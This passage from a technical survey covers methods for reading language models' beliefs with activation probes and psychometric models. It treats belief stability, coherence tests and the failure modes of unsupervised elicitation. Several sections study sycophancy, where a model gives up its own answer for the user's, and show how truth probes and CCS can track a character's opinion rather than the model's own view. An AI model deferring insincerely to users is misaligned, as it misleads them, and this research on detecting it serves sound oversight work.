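In 14 small models, Vicidomini also computed a separate truth axis for each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue or the continent of a place. The table of cosines between these axes can be treated like a table of correlations. In every model, its second-largest eigenvalue was between 8% and 37% of the largest. One shared direction therefore dominates for simple facts, although these ratios don't show how much of the sum of all the eigenvalues it accounts for.

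The fit is not perfect, since in 2% to 31% of groups of three axes, depending on the model, no choice of signs makes all three cosines positive. The pattern of cosines was similar across models. The correlation between two models' tables of cosines averaged 0.80 after Vicidomini divided it by √(r_A r_B), where r_A and r_B measure how well each table repeats with new samples of statements. Psychometricians use the same correction to compare tests that contain random error.

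These results fit a bifactor model, with a general factor for truth and smaller specific factors for subjects. The erasure experiment fits it less well. Ying and colleagues used their transfer and erasure scores to estimate how much truth information each possible group of domains shares. The estimates were largest for groups of three to six domains, rather than for all domains or single ones. A bifactor model can't represent a factor shared by, say, ethical, definitional and logical truth, so a multidimensional item response model with overlapping factors would be a better choice. The estimates are rough because they assume that AUROC adds up across shared directions. It doesn't in the example with 20 coordinates, where the first coordinate already brings AUROC close to 1 and the other 19 can add almost nothing.

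No one has fitted either model to these data, and transfer scores cannot replace a fit. A probe that works on geography but fails on medicine may show only differential item functioning, which requires a new slope or threshold, not a new dimension. To estimate general and specific factors, a researcher would apply every probe to the same statements and examine the correlations between their scores. Ying and colleagues have already computed these correlations for each test dataset, under the name weighted similarities. The next step would be to fit a single factor to each dataset's correlations and check whether the probes for sycophantic lying and for plain facts still form separate clusters.

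## Interacting beliefs: how one proposition bears on another

The tables described so far give each proposition its own row, and both families of models treat the rows as separate cases. In a fitted model, a high score for "Oslo is in Norway" does not change the estimate for "Oslo is in Sweden", although the two can't both be true. Representing that connection requires a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of truth values.

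### What separate probabilities leave open

Two beliefs interact if supposing that one proposition is true changes the degree of belief in the other. The separate degrees of belief don't settle whether this happens. Suppose a bag holds one red and one blue marble, and someone names a color twice. Each time the chance of red is 50%, but the two colors can be related in very different ways:

| How the second color comes about | Chance that both are red | Chance that the second is red if the first is |
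|---|---|---|
| Put the first marble back and draw again | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Keep the first marble out and draw the other | 0 | 0 |
| Look at the first marble again | 0.5 | 1 |

Two yes-or-no propositions have four combinations of truth values, so their joint distribution has three free numbers. The propositions' separate probabilities, a and b, fix two of them. The third can be the probability that both propositions are true, which may lie anywhere between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). With ten propositions, the joint distribution has 1,023 free numbers, and the separate probabilities fix only ten.

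Supposing that one proposition is true can change a model's belief in another the most when both are uncertain. If a model believes two facts to degree 0.99 each, supposing that one is true can't lower its belief in the other below about 0.99. Their connection shows only when we suppose that one of them is false. If the model believes both to degree 0.5, supposing that one is true can move its belief in the other anywhere from 0 to 1. Settled facts, which researchers prefer for training probes, are therefore poorly suited to studying interaction.

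### A hidden cause or direct links

Suppose a model's beliefs in three claims about last night tend to rise and fall together: the harbour was closed, the ferry didn't sail, and the flight was late. A hidden common cause might explain this, such as a belief that there was a storm. The beliefs might also support one another directly, since a closed harbour is a reason to think the ferry didn't sail.

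Item response models describe a common cause. For direct links, psychologists have borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Let x_i be 1 if the model holds claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(x) = exp(Σ_i μ_i x_i + Σ_(i<j) g_ij x_i x_j) / Z

Here μ_i is the model's tendency to hold claim i by itself, g_ij is the strength of the link between claims i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Given which other claims the model holds, the log-odds of holding claim i are μ_i plus the sum of its link strengths to those claims. With three claims, every μ_i equal to −1 and every g_ij equal to 1, the chance of holding a claim is 27% when the model holds neither of the others, 50% when it holds one and 73% when it holds both. The model holds all three claims 23.8% of the time, none of them 23.8% of the time, and each of the six mixed patterns 8.7% of the time.

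A Rasch model can produce exactly the same eight percentages. If all the links equal g and S is the number of claims held, the links contribute g(S² − S)/2 to the exponent. The factor exp(gS²/2) is the average of exp(√g S z) over a bell-shaped z with mean 0 and variance 1. Inside that average, S appears only to the first power, so the expression splits into one factor per claim. In other words, the claims are independent once z is fixed, and the log-odds of each are

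μ_i − g/2 + √g z

In the example this is z − 1.5, a Rasch model with a difficulty of 1.5 for every claim. The match is exact for one distribution of positions, and a normal distribution gives a close match when links are weak.

The same algebra works for unequal links. If each link is a product, g_ij = a_i a_j, the network matches a two-parameter model with discriminations a_i. Other patterns of links need more than one scale, but a network of n claims always has an equivalent item response model with at most n − 1 scales.

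Links between propositions complicate the counting of dimensions. Take the claims that Oslo is in Norway, in Sweden and in Denmark. Each rules out the other two, so all three links between them are negative. A single scale can't produce this pattern, because each link would be the product of two claims' discriminations, and the three products multiply to (a₁a₂a₃)², which can't be negative. With links of −4 between every pair, the equivalent item response model has two scales. A researcher who found two dimensions here might look for two hidden quantities when the data reflect only the rule that a city is in one country.

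To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would have to change the model's belief about the harbour alone, perhaps by shifting activations, and see whether its belief about the ferry also changes. If only the storm connects the two beliefs, the belief about the ferry shouldn't change. Telling the model that the harbour was closed isn't enough, because the closure is also evidence of a storm, so both accounts predict a stronger belief that the ferry didn't sail.

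Either model also needs a different table, with propositions as columns and states of one language model as rows. The same text always gives the same activations, so the rows must come from different contexts or pieces of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found that separate pieces of reasoning account for about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case, which suggests there is enough variation to study.

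Even so, a joint belief is different from readings that vary together. A model that always gives each marble a probability of 0.5 shows no variation, whichever row of the marble table describes its joint belief. To find out which row does, the researcher has to ask about the two propositions together.

### How well a belief survives beside others

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad do this with activations in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief is stable if it stays probable enough when we suppose true any claim the agent does not reject. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief about Paris.

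Graded belief stability is the share of suppositions that a belief survives:

γ(P) = share of statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(P | x) > t

If the model doesn't reject 1,000 other statements and its belief in P stays above the threshold t for 880 of them, γ is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues use Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-class probe to find out what a model rejects. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. A statement counts as believed if "true" is the most probable class, and as rejected if "false" is. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements, and it ranged from 0.36 to 0.56 depending on the model and subject.

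A second probe classifies sentences of the form "Given x, P." Its training labels follow a rule from the logic of conditionals. The sentence gets P's label if x is true or neither true nor false, and it is labeled "neither" if x is false. The probability this probe assigns to "true" serves as Pr(P | x). The experiment covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and nearly 30 million pairs of statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions.

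| | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability (median over models) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Variance in stability explained by P's own probability (median R²) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between models in what remains (median) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The R² values come from a flexible curve tested on statements left out of the fit. By this measure, how strongly the model believes P explains less than half of the variation in stability. Some of the rest must be measurement error, but error alone would not make different models agree, and 99% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive.

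It is less clear that the remainder reflects interacting beliefs. The training labels depend on whether x and P are true, not on whether x is relevant to P, and most pairs join unrelated facts, such as the locations of two cities. For a correct belief, a perfect probe would output "true" for nearly every x that the model doesn't reject, and stability would be close to 1. Lower stability probably comes from doubt about x, or from x disturbing the reading of P in ways that have little to do with evidence. Some sentences may be easier to disturb than others in every model, which would also explain the agreement. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish relations inside the model from shared features of the statements or the measurement.

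They also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with nearly equal probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and then challenged its answer three times with messages such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was small, with a median difference between 0.011 and 0.026 on the probability scale, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

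The consistent direction is the more persuasive part of this result, although the 36 combinations share statements and model families and so are not independent tests. The challenges also contain no new facts, so they measure how easily a user's doubt moves the model rather than how one belief bears on another.

### Four inequalities for conditional belief

The probes score P, x and "Given x, P." separately, so nothing guarantees that the three results fit together. Dies and colleagues prove exactly when they do. Write each result as a triple of probabilities for true, false and neither: p for P, a for x and c for the conditional. A single joint distribution can produce all three triples if and only if

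c_T ≤ p_T

c_F ≤ p_F

a_F ≤ c_N

c_N ≤ p_N + a_F

The inequalities follow from the labelling rule. The conditional is true only when P is true and x is not false, so it can't be true more often than P is. The second inequality holds for the same reason. The third holds because the conditional is neither true nor false whenever x is false. The last holds because the conditional can be neither only if x is false or P is neither.

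Take P = (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), x = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and a conditional of (0.50, 0.05, 0.45). All four inequalities hold, since 0.50 ≤ 0.70, 0.05 ≤ 0.10, 0.30 ≤ 0.45 and 0.45 ≤ 0.50. Subtracting the conditional from P gives the row for a false x, and the rest of the joint distribution follows:

| | P true | P false | P neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true or neither | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
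| x false | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A conditional of (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) violates the first and third inequalities. The first would require 0.75 ≤ 0.70, so the probability that x is false and P is true would have to be −0.05. The third fails because x is false with probability 0.30, but the conditional is neither true nor false with probability only 0.20.

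At most 0.21% of the measured pairs in any setting satisfied all four inequalities exactly, so Dies and colleagues also measured the smallest root-mean-square change to each pair's nine numbers that would make them coherent. The median was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicine and 0.062 for words. The failing example above, a conditional that breaks two of the rules, is 0.030 from the nearest coherent set of numbers, which is closer than a typical pair about medicine or words.

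Even a small distance is weak evidence of interaction. A probe that copied P's triple regardless of x would satisfy every inequality as long as a_F is no larger than p_N. When both statements are almost certainly true, as they are for many cities, copying P's triple is nearly the only coherent answer.

The test also checks only one pair at a time, so it can miss incoherence among three propositions. Suppose three propositions are each believed to degree 0.5, and the conditional probabilities make each one the opposite of the other two. Each pair is coherent on its own, but no joint distribution fits all three pairs, because at least two of any three yes-or-no propositions must have the same truth value.

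By the first inequality, a coherent score for "Given x, P." can never exceed the probability of P alone, so the score can't reflect evidence in favour of P. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.50 to rain, 0.60 to a wet road, and 0.48 to both. Conditioning on the wet road should raise the probability of rain to 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.80, but the coherent score is 0.48, which looks like a slight fall.

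The belief that sets the threshold is affected most. Its own probability equals t, so no coherent conditional score can exceed t, and its stability would be zero whatever the other beliefs were. Part of the relationship between stability and P's own probability therefore follows from the definition. The measured scores exceed P's own probability in 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the setting, but those cases are errors under this framework.

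Dies and colleagues chose the unnormalized score on purpose, so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief. Their alternative uses a probe with nine classes on sentences of the form "x and P." and keeps only the cases in which the conditional is true or false:

Pr(P | x) = (J_TT + J_NT) / (J_TT + J_NT + J_TF + J_NF)

J_NT is the probability that x is neither true nor false and P is true, and the other terms are defined likewise. In the coherent example, the normalized score rises from 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.875, for P alone to 0.50 / 0.55, or 0.91, with x, so x slightly supports P. The unnormalized score falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

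Normalizing also has drawbacks. A conditional of (0.01, 0, 0.99) gets a score of 1, even though the model has almost no view on it. The estimates also change when the researcher writes "P and x" instead of "x and P", which shouldn't matter for a joint belief. With this version, nearly all beliefs in every subject had a stability close to 1, and the less stable belief moved more under challenge in 26 of 36 settings, down from 30. The two versions ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81. So stability scores may be useful for comparing beliefs within one model and subject, but a value such as 0.88 has no fixed meaning.

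### Answers to neighbouring questions

Interactions between beliefs should also affect a model's answers. For example, a model that knows a mathematician's career well should be less likely to confuse that person with a colleague. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model always names Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other speakers agree on Jacob Palis.

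Their explanation is close to a latent class model. They suppose that each fact is in one of two hidden states. In the structured state, the model answers related questions consistently, and in the unstructured state it has memorized an isolated fact. But they don't estimate the sizes of these classes or the chance of a correct answer in each. They compute a score instead:

score = p(target) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m]^(1/m)

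The first term is the share of attempts in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the same shares for m neighbouring questions. If the model always answers the target correctly and its shares for four neighbours are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.36^(1/4), or 0.77. The score is zero if there is even one neighbour that the model never answers correctly.

Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 questions with about eight neighbours each and tested four models on those they had answered with perfect consistency. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the prompt included other speakers who gave or hinted at a wrong answer:

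| Model | Lowest-scoring 35% of questions | Highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Answers to neighbouring questions thus provide information that repeating the target question does not. These drops are far smaller than the drop in the first experiment, so the 33.8% should not be read as a general rate of fragile belief.

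A continuous scale from isolated to well-connected facts would predict the same table, so the results don't require two classes. The score also measures accuracy as much as coherence. A model that firmly believed Palis held the post, and answered every related question to match, would score zero even though its beliefs were coherent.

Fitting the latent class model would take a small change of design. Each fact has different neighbours, so the columns of the table have no common meaning. The columns could instead represent the three types of neighbour that Xu and colleagues generated: prerequisites, logical implications and loosely associated facts. One yes-or-no indicator of each type would be just enough to identify two classes, and more indicators would allow a comparison with a continuous scale. Answers to questions about the same person would probably share errors, so the researcher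 would have to check local independence.

### Whether models store joint beliefs

A language model might store separate probabilities rather than joint beliefs, because separate probabilities take far fewer numbers than a full joint distribution. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in small transformers, the type of network that language models use, trained on artificial sequences for which the ideal predictions are known exactly.

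Five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state, jointly determined every token. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five. To predict the next token, a network could track the joint state of all five, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each one separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The network also represented the processes along directions nearly at right angles to one another.

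Separate tracking loses nothing if the processes are independent given the observed tokens. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A random token carries no information about any of the five processes, but an observer can't be sure which tokens are random. Beliefs about the five then become linked, because a token is informative about all of them or none. At every level of noise, the networks still learned a representation with about ten dimensions early in training. With a lot of noise, they later added dimensions and recovered some of the lost information, but with a little noise they stayed at about ten, even though this made their predictions worse.

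These networks had four layers and a vocabulary of 433 tokens, and the processes are far simpler than propositions about the world. If the preference also holds in large models, a researcher could get an accurate reading for each of two propositions but find no stored trace of how they are related. The model might still compute the relation when both appear in the same text.

### Coherence within and across conversations

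Recent tests of stated probabilities are consistent with this account. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5 should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, losing 10 cents either way. A set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it breaks a law of probability.

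The tests used 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions and covered three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, a specific event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

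Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent representation to keep their answers consistent across chats. Within a single chat, a model can see its earlier answer of 0.6 and subtract it from one, so its coherence there may come from simple arithmetic.

Asking the same question repeatedly within one context provides another test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B give a sequence of answers to a multiple-choice question and tracked θ_n, its probabilities for the next answer after n answers. The model's own answers bring no new evidence from outside, so coherence requires that

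E[θ_(n+k) | the first n answers] = θ_n

For example, suppose the probability of option B is now 0.70. It may rise to 0.76 if the next answer is B and fall to 0.56 if it isn't, because its expected value is still 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.70. But it shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. In practice, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the sequence with five answers from ordinary, separate attempts removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for coherence but does not prove it.

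Reasoning improves how models combine several pieces of evidence. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, then told the models how hidden attributes are distributed in each family and how those attributes affect test results. The models had to work out how probable a result was for each family, and Bayes' rule then determined the right degrees of belief. Without reasoning, the models strayed far from the right values within a few observations. With reasoning, recent models came close to them in the simpler version of the task. The harder version requires approximating the probabilities by simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also came close to the right values there once it could run code.

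Probing a model's activations for each statement in a separate pass is like asking each question in a new chat. The readings may be incoherent even if the model would reconcile the two beliefs when it considered them together. To measure an interaction, the researcher should put both propositions in one context, let the model reason about them, and then take the readings.

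## Finding beliefs that a truth direction misses

A context that lets a model reconcile two of its beliefs can also show which answer the user wants. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes were almost useless for detecting when a model gave up its own answer for the user's. Comparing readings of the same proposition with and without the user's opinion in the context can reveal such cases, but only if the statistical model records which context each reading came from.

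### Two patterns with the same score

Suppose a researcher takes four yes-or-no readings of each proposition, two in neutral contexts and two in contexts where the user expects the opposite answer, "no". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that there are only two classes of propositions, equally large. The table gives the chance of a yes in each context:

| Class | Neutral A | Neutral B | Opposed A | Opposed B |
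|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uninformed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A context-dependent proposition produces the pattern yes, yes, no, no with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656. An uninformed one produces it with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. A proposition with this pattern is therefore context-dependent with probability 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.0625) = 0.91. For the pattern yes, no, yes, no, the two likelihoods are 0.0081 and 0.0625, so the probability that the proposition is context-dependent falls to 0.11.

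Both patterns contain two yes answers, so the Rasch model gives the two propositions the same score, in the middle of the scale. Averaging the four readings of a truth probe does the same. We can't tell from this score whether the language model has a view that it drops when the user disagrees, or no view at all.

The name "context-dependent" doesn't explain why the readings change. The model may still believe the proposition and only defer to the user, or the user may have changed what the model believes.

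### A detection procedure

A researcher who doesn't know the classes in advance could look for them in six steps:

1. Choose indicators whose contexts differ in a known way.
2. Fit a model with one dimension.
3. Look for propositions that fit it unusually and for indicators that remain associated.
4. Fit models with more classes or dimensions.
5. Predict indicators left out of the fit.
6. Test the result on planted beliefs and by changing activations.

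A real dataset would also contain some propositions that the model believes in every context and others that it rejects in every context. The resulting four classes need at least five yes-or-no indicators, so three neutral and three opposed contexts would be a sensible minimum. If the model rejects a proposition in neutral contexts, the user in the opposed contexts has to expect "yes".

The two kinds of context should differ only in the user's opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) pairs multiple-choice questions that include an opinion with versions of the same questions in which the opinion is neutralised. It counts agreement as sycophancy only when the opinion changed the answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies cases in which a model answers correctly and then switches after the user disagrees. That design is less suitable here because the model's first answer becomes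 part of the context for the second.

Activations can reveal differences that don't show up in a model's answers. A model that sincerely agrees with a user may give the same answer as one that agrees only to please them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the activation directions for these two kinds of agreement diverged starting at about layer 10.

### What one dimension leaves unexplained

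Suppose the four classes are equally large, and the model says yes to 90% of the propositions it firmly believes and 10% of those it firmly rejects. Among the example's four readings, two from the same kind of context have a correlation of 0.46, and two from different kinds have a correlation of 0.21. A single dimension that affected all four readings equally would give every pair a correlation of about 0.29. That would leave correlations of 0.17 within a kind of context and −0.08 between kinds unexplained, which suggests that the missing influence is the user's opinion.

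A one-dimensional model can also fit the data when its dimension is unrelated to truth. If the dataset contained only the two classes of the original example, a model that allows negative slopes would need just one dimension, which would run from uninformed to context-dependent.

Leftover correlations describe pairs of indicators. To find individual propositions that don't fit, a researcher can adapt person-fit statistics, which test designers use to find people with unlikely patterns of answers, by treating each proposition as a person. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* (Felt, Castaneda and colleagues, 2017) applied one of these statistics to a quality-of-life questionnaire completed by 394 patients. No patient had an extreme total score, but 18 had unusual patterns of answers.

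Their statistic, lz, starts from the log-likelihood of a pattern under the fitted model:

l = Σ_j [y_j log P_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − P_j)]

lz = (l − E(l)) / SD(l)

E(l) and SD(l) are the model's predicted mean and standard deviation of l, so a strongly negative lz means the pattern is unlikely under the model. A simpler index counts Guttman errors. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, a paper on careless survey answers, defines a Guttman error as a pair of items with a no on the easier item and a yes on the harder one.

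In the four-class example, 60% of neutral readings and 40% of opposed ones are yes. Suppose the one-dimensional model gives a proposition in the middle of its scale these same chances:

| Pattern (neutral A and B, opposed A and B) | Guttman errors | lz |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0 | 1.63 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 1 | −0.41 |
| no, no, yes, yes | 4 | −2.45 |

The context-dependent propositions we want to find fit the model best. Opposed contexts get fewer yes answers, so the model rates them as harder items and predicts a yes to the easy items and a no to the hard ones. A researcher who inspected only badly fitting propositions would miss these.

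Felt and colleagues look at both ends of the distribution, which helps because a pattern can also fit suspiciously well. A better remedy is to vary the strength of the wording in both kinds of context. "Is it plausible that the bridge will open this year?" may get more yes answers in an opposed context than "Is it certain that the bridge will open this year?" gets in a neutral one. If so, a proposition that gets a yes to the neutral "certain" question and a no to the opposed "plausible" question has a Guttman error.

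These statistics need more than four indicators and careful cut-offs. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites Snijders's 2001 proof that lz does not follow the standard normal distribution when the researcher estimates each position from the same answers. *Child development with the D-score* uses outfit, the average of the squared residuals, each divided by its expected variance, and gives 3 as the customary threshold. If the predicted chances are all 60% or 40%, outfit can't exceed 1.5, so that threshold would flag nothing. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* checks its latent classes against three person-fit indices because each index misses some kinds of unusual answers.

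### Richer models and held-out readings

Under the four-class model, a proposition with the pattern yes, yes, no, no has a 0.89 probability of being context-dependent, and one with the pattern yes, no, yes, no has a 0.72 probability of being uninformed. A model with two continuous scales, one for belief and one for deference to the user, might fit equally well. The tests that distinguish classes from continua apply here too.

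Predicting new readings is a stronger check. In the two-class example, suppose the researcher fits the model to the four readings and then adds one new neutral context and one new opposed context:

| Prediction based on | Chance of yes, neutral | Chance of yes, opposed |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern yes, yes, no, no | 87% | 13% |
| The pattern yes, no, yes, no | 55% | 45% |
| Two yes answers, pattern ignored | 76% | 24% |

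If the new readings match the first two rows, the classes contain information that the total score loses. The new contexts should have different users and wording, because otherwise the model may only be predicting patterns specific to one prompt.

### The most prominent structure may not be belief

A model can pass that check even when its classes are unrelated to the language model's beliefs. A method without labels finds whatever structure is most prominent in the data, which may be a character's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection to Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in 2023. It applies equally to latent class and item response models, because any variable that explains why the indicators vary together raises the likelihood.

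They show that any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest possible loss, and they prove that a probe that falls short of this minimum is no more informative. Given any trained probe and any other way of sorting the questions, one can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the two disagree. The new probe matches the other sorting and has the same loss as the original, provided the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike. A researcher therefore can't use the loss to determine which sorting represents knowledge.

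In practice, the activations determine which feature a method finds. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and some CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. The two other unsupervised methods they tried, one based on the direction of greatest variation and the other on two clusters, also found the word.

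The film reviews with Alice's opinion, described earlier, gave a similar result, although the prompt strongly encouraged it by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A subtler prompt never stated Alice's view of the text being classified. It gave examples in which Alice classified texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give, though they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. The other two unsupervised methods remained accurate.

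Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Those beliefs are also consistent under negation, so a method that looks for consistency can find any of them, and adding more rules of logic won't exclude the beliefs of a character who reasons well. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that their own probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion. In the explicit version, a probe could succeed by checking whether the prompt repeated "positive" or "negative" or used each word once.

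Researchers can reduce this risk through the design of the indicators. Suppose readings follow Alice's opinion 90% of the time, whether or not the proposition is true. If Alice has the same opinion of a proposition in every column, any two columns correlate at 0.64, and a two-class model sorts propositions by her opinion. If the researcher draws her opinion independently for each column, the correlation is zero and her opinion only adds noise. This works only for influences that the researcher can vary, which excludes a claim's political slant because it is the same in every context.

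Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B statements from a fact-checking website and asked whether they were correct. Nearly all the methods they tried produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, they gave the model correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the problem is worst for features that are prominent in the model.

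Combining many probes doesn't reliably solve this. Canavan and colleagues took 128 or 256 probes and reversed any that disagreed with the majority, much as a latent class model learns how each indicator relates to the classes. Their combinations resisted some distractions better than single probes but failed on others. The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, their scores varied nearly as much for the value judgements, which had no right answer, as for the maths. A researcher might therefore conclude that the model firmly believes a proposition on which it has no view.

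A method without labels also can't find a concept that the language model is unlikely to use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are consistent and predict one another well. The search did no better than chance on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

### Removing the distraction first

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) reply in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that researchers can remove a prominent distraction before they train the probe. When the word "Banana" ends both members of a contrast pair, taking the difference between them should already cancel it. They suggest that it survives because the model also represents combinations, such as a positive label together with "Banana", which differ between the two members.

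Their method averages the two activations of each pair. One member calls the review positive and the other calls it negative, so the average should contain little information about which is right, but it still contains the random word. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, which separates "Banana" from "Shed". Within each cluster, the method subtracts the average activation for each label, as CCS does for the whole dataset, and divides by the standard deviation. The probe trains on what remains. The table shows its accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews in Mistral-7B:

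| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS after cluster normalization | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| The same after cluster normalization | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The distraction was also weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few CCS probes in Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, and most were at chance. Laurito and colleagues tried the experiment with Alice's unstated opinion on three models and couldn't reproduce the original result.

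Cluster normalization does not solve the harder part of the objection. Telling the model to answer as a careful professor raised the accuracy of CCS on common misconceptions from 0.66 to 0.76. With cluster normalization, it still rose from 0.65 to 0.76. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distracting features but can't separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of someone it simulates. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on some of their tests and report that it didn't change their conclusions.

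### The model's beliefs and other people's

If a model represents its own view and a character's view separately, a researcher could measure both and see which one a latent variable follows. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such separate representations in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only some versions of the story.

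Researchers trained probes on each attention head to predict whether a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" was true in a story, and whether Noor, a character in the story, believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the sentence was true. Most were no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers was over 80% accurate. Probes on some heads could also classify all four combinations of truth and belief.

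Shifting the activations showed that these representations affect the model's answers. When a character had missed the change, Mistral-7B correctly identified the character's belief 33% of the time. Shifting activations along a direction for "the character believes it, but it is false" raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy for characters who had seen the change from 95% to 85%. Random directions had almost no effect.

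In these stories, the view of an all-knowing reader was much easier to find than the character's, which is encouraging for methods that find the most prominent structure. The all-knowing view also seems more stable. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found that irrelevant details of the prompt changed representations of other people's beliefs but had little effect on those of the all-knowing view. However, the labels for that view came from the story, so the probes show that the model follows the plot without showing what it believes about the world.

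The representation of Noor's belief may not be specific to minds either. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three kinds of outdated record in Qwen2.5-14B: a false belief, a photograph of a scene that has since changed, and a computer program's copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how much the answer changed.

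In all three tasks, largely the same attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, signalled that the record no longer matched the facts. The effects of individual heads correlated at 0.76 to 0.90 between tasks. Later heads then retrieved the old or the current answer. A direction taken from the photograph prompts moved answers about beliefs slightly more than one from the belief prompts did. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to belief. A researcher who finds a class of "other people's beliefs" should check whether outdated photographs fall into it too.

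A model playing a character may voice views that differ from its own. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and measured truth-probe scores for false claims that each character would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminous ether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on 300 in-character replies raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model withdrew most of the claims and defended 14%.

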